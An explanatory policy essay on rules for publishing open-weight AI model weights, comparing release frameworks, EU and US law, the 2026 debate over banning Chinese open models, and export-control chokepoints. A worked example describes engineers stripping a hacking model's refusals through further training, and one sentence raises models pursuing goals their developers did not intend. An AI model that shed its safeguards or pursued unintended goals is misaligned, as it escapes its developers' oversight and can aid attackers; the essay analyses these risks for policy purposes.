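In a framework published in November 2026, Tse and colleagues ask developers to sort each model into one of three zones. A developer can publish the weights of a green model with ordinary documentation. A yellow model needs extra safeguards and a restricted or staged release, and a red model stays unreleased while the developer reassesses it.

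The developer chooses a zone by considering where people will run the model, who might misuse it, what it could do after hostile further training, and how well society could withstand the harm. A model is too dangerous to publish when the first three factors together outweigh the fourth. A model that is unacceptable this year could therefore become acceptable next year if defences improve. Tse and colleagues want lower thresholds for open-weight models than for hosted ones, because a developer can't screen the people who use a downloaded copy.

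They offer no formula for combining the four factors, and they expect developers with different risk tolerances to reach different conclusions about the same model. That is a serious weakness in a shared rule, especially one that leaves the decision to the company that wants to release the model. They cite Z.ai's short delay in releasing the GLM-5.3 weights as an example of the framework in practice.

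Zhang's proposal to describe the attacker before testing concerns an earlier step. Zhang compares this to medical researchers registering their analysis before a trial. A developer that has committed to a description can't switch to a less capable attacker when the results look bad. Zhang leaves staged release and acceptable levels of risk to later work, so this proposal can improve the other two proposals but not replace them.

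| | *Beyond the Binary* | Tse and colleagues | Zhang |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What triggers a restriction** | The model exceeds a threshold and the developer can't show that the risks are under control | The developer places the model in the yellow or red zone | Not covered |
| **Who decides** | Safety institutes set thresholds, and developers follow them | The developer | Not covered |
| **What evidence is needed** | Standard tests for specific threats, and a structured argument that the model is safe | Tests of the model after tampering, and a comparison with existing models | Tests designed for an attacker whose skills and resources the developer has described in advance |
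| **What happens after release** | Providers of restricted access keep checking who uses the model | Download sites and hosting companies watch for dangerous copies | Not covered |
| **What happens if a foreign developer ignores the rule** | Institutes in different countries try to agree on standards, but have no penalty | No penalty, though the rival's model changes the comparison | Not covered |

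### One model under two of the proposals

Suppose a Canadian company has trained a model, M, that is good at hacking. Its engineers remove M's refusals, train it further and test it on 100 systems. M breaks into 12. The best open-weight model already available breaks into 11, and the best hosted model breaks into 25. Suppose that breaking into more than 10 systems counts as a warning and more than 20 as unacceptable. These numbers are invented.

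Under *Beyond the Binary*, M is above the threshold and has no safeguards that would survive further training, so the company would offer it to verified researchers or in a sandbox and would not publish the weights. The existence of a similar open-weight model does not change this, because the company has to show that M itself is safe.

Under the framework from Tse and colleagues, M is yellow. The company might first give M to security firms, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. It would also compare M with the model that breaks into 11 systems and find that M adds very little. If the security firms found nothing alarming, the company could reasonably publish M's weights after a few weeks.

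The two proposals therefore agree about the first stage but disagree about the last. If the company is acting alone, publication seems the better answer, because withholding M would leave attackers with a rival model that is almost as good and deprive defenders of a slightly better one. But a fixed threshold is much more useful when most developers have to obey it. If the institutes' threshold had also bound the company that published the rival model, attackers might have had neither model.

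*Beyond the Binary* also calls for evidence that may not exist. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". If Krueger is right, an institute that insisted on proof of safety would never approve a model above the threshold. To approve any, it would have to accept evidence that the remaining risk was low.

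Zhang's proposal could change M's result under either rule. Suppose a team that spent $1 million had the 12 successes, while an amateur with $5,000 had two. If the company had said beforehand that it was worried about amateurs, M would pass easily. But that result would be too optimistic, because a professional team could train a better hacking model from M and post it for amateurs to download. The company should test what amateurs can do with such a model.

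### The law in Europe

The European Union's AI Act does not prohibit publishing a model's weights. It exempts developers from its documentation duties if they release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, architecture and instructions for use. These developers must still meet the Act's duties on copyright and training content. A licence that restricts who may use the model, as Llama's does, may not qualify.

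Models with systemic risk don't qualify, so their developers have to test them, report serious incidents and protect them against theft, whether or not they publish the weights. Some of these duties fit open-weight models badly. Protecting the weights matters only until publication, and a developer may never hear about an incident involving a downloaded copy. *Beyond the Binary* notes that the EU's code of practice recognises that monitoring is difficult and encourages open-weight developers to concentrate on safeguards before release and on warning the people who will use the model.

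Tse and colleagues point out that anyone who significantly changes a model's abilities or risks can become its legal provider and take on these duties. This makes sense for a company that adapts a model and sells the result, but it is unlikely to affect someone who removes a model's refusals and posts the new version anonymously.

The Act covers foreign companies that offer their models in the EU, so a Chinese or American developer has the same duties as a French one. If the developer ignores them, regulators can act against its business in Europe, but they can't recover the weights.

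### American policy since 2024

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, recommended against restricting the open-weight models then available, but wanted the government to keep the ability to restrict open weights later, according to CEPA, a foreign-policy think tank. NTIA noted that other laboratories had already used the design of Meta's Llama 2 to build models of similar ability, and warned that such copying could undercut American controls on chips.

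The Biden administration's "AI diffusion" rule of January 2025 placed export controls on the weights of some advanced closed models but exempted published weights. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* pointed out that a foreign developer using American chips could escape the controls by publishing its model's weights. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025.

Its AI Action Plan, issued that July, encouraged American companies to publish open models. *China now leads the U.S. in this key part of the AI race* reports that the administration wanted open AI "founded on American values" to become a global standard. The plan's goal of gaining influence by spreading American models is different from deciding whether a particular model is safe to publish.

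The June 2026 order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was the first American export control on particular AI models. It was a letter telling Anthropic that it now needed a licence. Lawyers disagree about whether such a letter can cover a hosted model, whose weights never leave the company's servers. One issue, raised in an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, is whether a company has "exported" anything when a foreigner types a question and receives an answer.

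Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech under American law, but still recommends that any licensing system include protections for speech. Including them from the start would make a court less likely to strike down the whole system later.

### The July 2026 argument over a ban

In July 2026, news outlets reported that some US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026) expected the government to put some Chinese technology companies on the Entity List. American firms need a licence to export certain goods to a company on that list. Listing could make it harder for a developer to buy chips, but would not stop anyone from downloading its models.

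On 24 July, 77 organisations signed a letter defending open weights, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, shared it, and Microsoft (2026) published the same text. The letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, predicts that American leadership will be judged by whether the country builds an open ecosystem that reaches every sector, not by "one frontier AI model". Its signatories argue that open weights "make advanced AI more accessible, adaptable, and widely available".

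Three days later Anthropic published a reply by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Some people had accused the company of wanting a ban to protect its business. Amodei wrote that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called such models "a public good" if they lack dangerous capabilities. He argued that banning American businesses from using open-weights models would miss the people he was worried about, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

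Amodei's main fear was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military dominance or repression. He thought it didn't matter whether that government published its weights, since the most dangerous model might be one it trained in secret for its army. His second fear was that people would misuse powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that models would pursue goals their developers did not intend. He thought open weights could be riskier in these cases because nobody can monitor or withdraw them.

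He proposed three measures instead of a ban:

- keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, and stopping smuggling
- deterring large-scale distillation by Chinese companies
- requiring safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before release

The two sides agree on more than the public argument suggested. Both reject a ban, say open weights help competition and give customers more control, and favour targeted rules on distillation. They disagree about safety. Amodei rejected the letter's claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite at least as likely, and gave the example of biology, where an attacker might make a pathogen quickly while a defence took years.

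Experience with software partly supports both sides. Hugging Face used an open-weight model to investigate a break-in after hosted models refused, but GLM-5.3 also turned Firefox's published security fixes into attacks. The letter's general claim about defenders is therefore too strong. Amodei's suggestion that developers settle the question by testing each model is more sensible, though these tests can't measure how fast hospitals or software companies will respond.

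All the main participants have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to companies that want to run models themselves, and Microsoft rents them computing power. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and two of its three measures would slow its Chinese competitors. Amodei acknowledged that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but said this had never been his goal. The law firm Mishcon de Reya objected that fear of AI "in the wrong state's hands" may be a good basis for American policy but "is not a safety argument". That is a fair criticism of the first fear, but the second fear applies to models from any country.

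The Next Web noted that Anthropic had made a similar argument to the letter's in June. When the government restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company objected that other models offered the same capability, so the order mostly hurt people who follow the rules. This objection is consistent with Anthropic's call for testing, but it suggests that testers should compare a model with its competitors before a government restricts it, as Tse and colleagues recommend.

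An article in Tech Policy Press called banning open models "a terrible idea" but argued that their developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks like everyone else. Amodei's testing requirement could be one way to do this, but he did not specify who would run the tests or what result would stop a release. Without those details, the requirement would provide evidence about a model but no rule for deciding whether to release it.

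A ban was still hypothetical in the autumn. In *Where the Weight Lies*, published on 4 November, Meyers (2026) asked what one would look like and whether anyone could implement it.

### What export controls can reach

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that although a developer loses control of a model once its weights are public, export controls can still work, "but only at the right chokepoints". A chokepoint is a step that a government can block because few companies control it.

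Chips are the clearest example, because a developer needs thousands of advanced ones to train a leading model and few companies can make them. Chip controls can slow a foreign developer that ignores every release rule, which none of the three proposals can do. But they are imprecise, because the same chips train both harmless and dangerous models. They also work slowly and don't affect models that already exist.

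A hosted model is another chokepoint, since its provider can refuse customers. The June order showed how quickly a provider can cut off access and how disruptive that can be. Controls on hosted access can also make distillation harder, though resellers got around Anthropic's own restrictions and supplied Chinese companies with Claude.

A government can keep a model's weights from spreading only before they are published. American export rules generally exempt software that is already public, so the government would have to stop the developer before publication or change the rules. Telling American download sites and cloud companies to drop the model after publication would mostly inconvenience law-abiding users.

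The United States had a similar experience with encryption software in the 1990s. CEPA recounts that the Clinton administration loosened its export controls in 1996, after it became clear that the controls left foreign internet users less secure and hurt American companies, with little evidence that they worked. The comparison is a good warning about controlling published software, but it is less persuasive about controlling chips, because a skilled programmer could write encryption software on an ordinary computer, while nobody can train a leading AI model on one.

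### China has not settled its policy

The best open-weight models are Chinese, so decisions in Beijing may affect what attackers can download more than decisions in Washington do. On 17 July 2026 China's leader, Xi Jinping, told a conference in Shanghai that countries should encourage "open source and openness". Many listeners took this as a commitment to open weights, but Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, disagreed because Xi called for security and "controllability" in the same speech. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* adds that the Chinese phrase for "open source" is broad enough to include chip designs, so Xi could keep his promise without any open-weight models.

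Webster, a China specialist at Stanford University, thought the Chinese government had not decided how to balance openness and control. Open models have brought Chinese companies users, investors and goodwill around the world. They also suit companies that lack the chips to serve every customer themselves. Webster considered several developments that might persuade officials to restrict open models anyway.

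Webster thought political dissent was unlikely to make Chinese officials stop the publication of models, because the state already watches the Chinese internet closely and a dissident would struggle to reach many people unnoticed. Two more plausible reasons were a cyberattack on Chinese systems, especially if a Chinese model had made it possible, and a demonstration, even in a laboratory, that a model could help create a pathogen. But officials might respond to either by requiring better safeguards instead of stopping publication. They may also feel they have time, since leading Chinese models trail American ones by about six months and new dangers will probably appear in the United States first.

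Companies may close their models without being ordered to. Alibaba offered the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 only through hosted access, probably for business reasons, and then returned to publishing weights with Qwen 3.8.

Nine days before Xi's speech, Reuters reported that China's Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai and discussed reducing foreign access to their most advanced models (cited in CNAS, 2026). The options went as far as barring public release. In *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, Fedasiuk (2026) wrote on 1 October that China's most powerful models were unlikely to remain freely downloadable.

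On 16 October China's government published a draft list of technologies whose export it would prohibit or restrict. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that 23 of the 40 additions concern AI. The list would prohibit exporting the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence or critical infrastructure. According to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026), the list would also prohibit exporting technology for generating malicious code and restrict exporting technology for finding software flaws. Companies could still export restricted technology if they followed the rules.

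AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying models abroad if they contain restricted technology, but excludes access through an API. A foreign customer could therefore keep using a hosted Chinese model even if its weights could not leave the country. American practice is nearly the reverse. In June the US government cut off foreigners from a hosted model, while published weights generally remained free of export controls. China's approach would do more to limit unmonitored copies, but foreign customers would have to send their data to a Chinese company.

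CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* describes the draft as a possible shift away from China's long support for open-weight models. The effect depends on how officials define deployment abroad. If the definition includes posting weights on a public website, a successor to GLM-5.3 could need government permission. So far the draft has not stopped publication. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro 19 days later.

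### If one country holds back alone

Critics argue that national restrictions only move users to another country's models. Lawfare noted that soon after the June order, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under a permissive licence and advertised that anyone, anywhere, could run it. Around the same time, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. The order did not cause these releases, since neither developer could have trained its model in a few days, but they do show that foreign customers had alternatives. Many had already chosen them. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), published by a US congressional commission in March, reported that the Qwen models had the largest family of derived models on Hugging Face.

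This objection combines two separate concerns. A country that restricts its own models may lose customers and influence even if foreign models are somewhat worse. Whether the restriction makes the world safer depends on how good those foreign models are at the dangerous task.

Raschka's measurements of lag give a rough idea of what each country's restraint would achieve. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the best hosted models when its weights came out on 4 November. By 1 December, 27 days later, it was 91 days behind, and Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind. If the United States had banned publication of Ergo, the best downloadable model would have been just as good. If Chinese companies had published nothing, and no other country had published a better model than Ergo, the best downloadable model would have been 84 days further behind. These figures measure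 general ability, so the lag in hacking or biology could be larger or smaller.

Restraint by the developer of a leading closed model is different, because nobody else may have anything as good. People limited to downloadable models had nothing as good as Mythos Preview for about 20 weeks. An article in Just Security similarly says that export controls may "buy time" but can no longer determine who leads in AI.

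A country can therefore gain something by acting alone on hacking, provided its defenders use the extra time. It would gain much less in biology, where one country that published a dangerous model could undo everyone else's restraint. Amodei accepted that testing would have to be global and include China, and thought limited cooperation against AI-made biological weapons might be possible because China would benefit too. An agreement limited to biology would leave most open-weight models unrestricted, and both governments would have a reason to join because neither could expect a pandemic to stay outside its borders.
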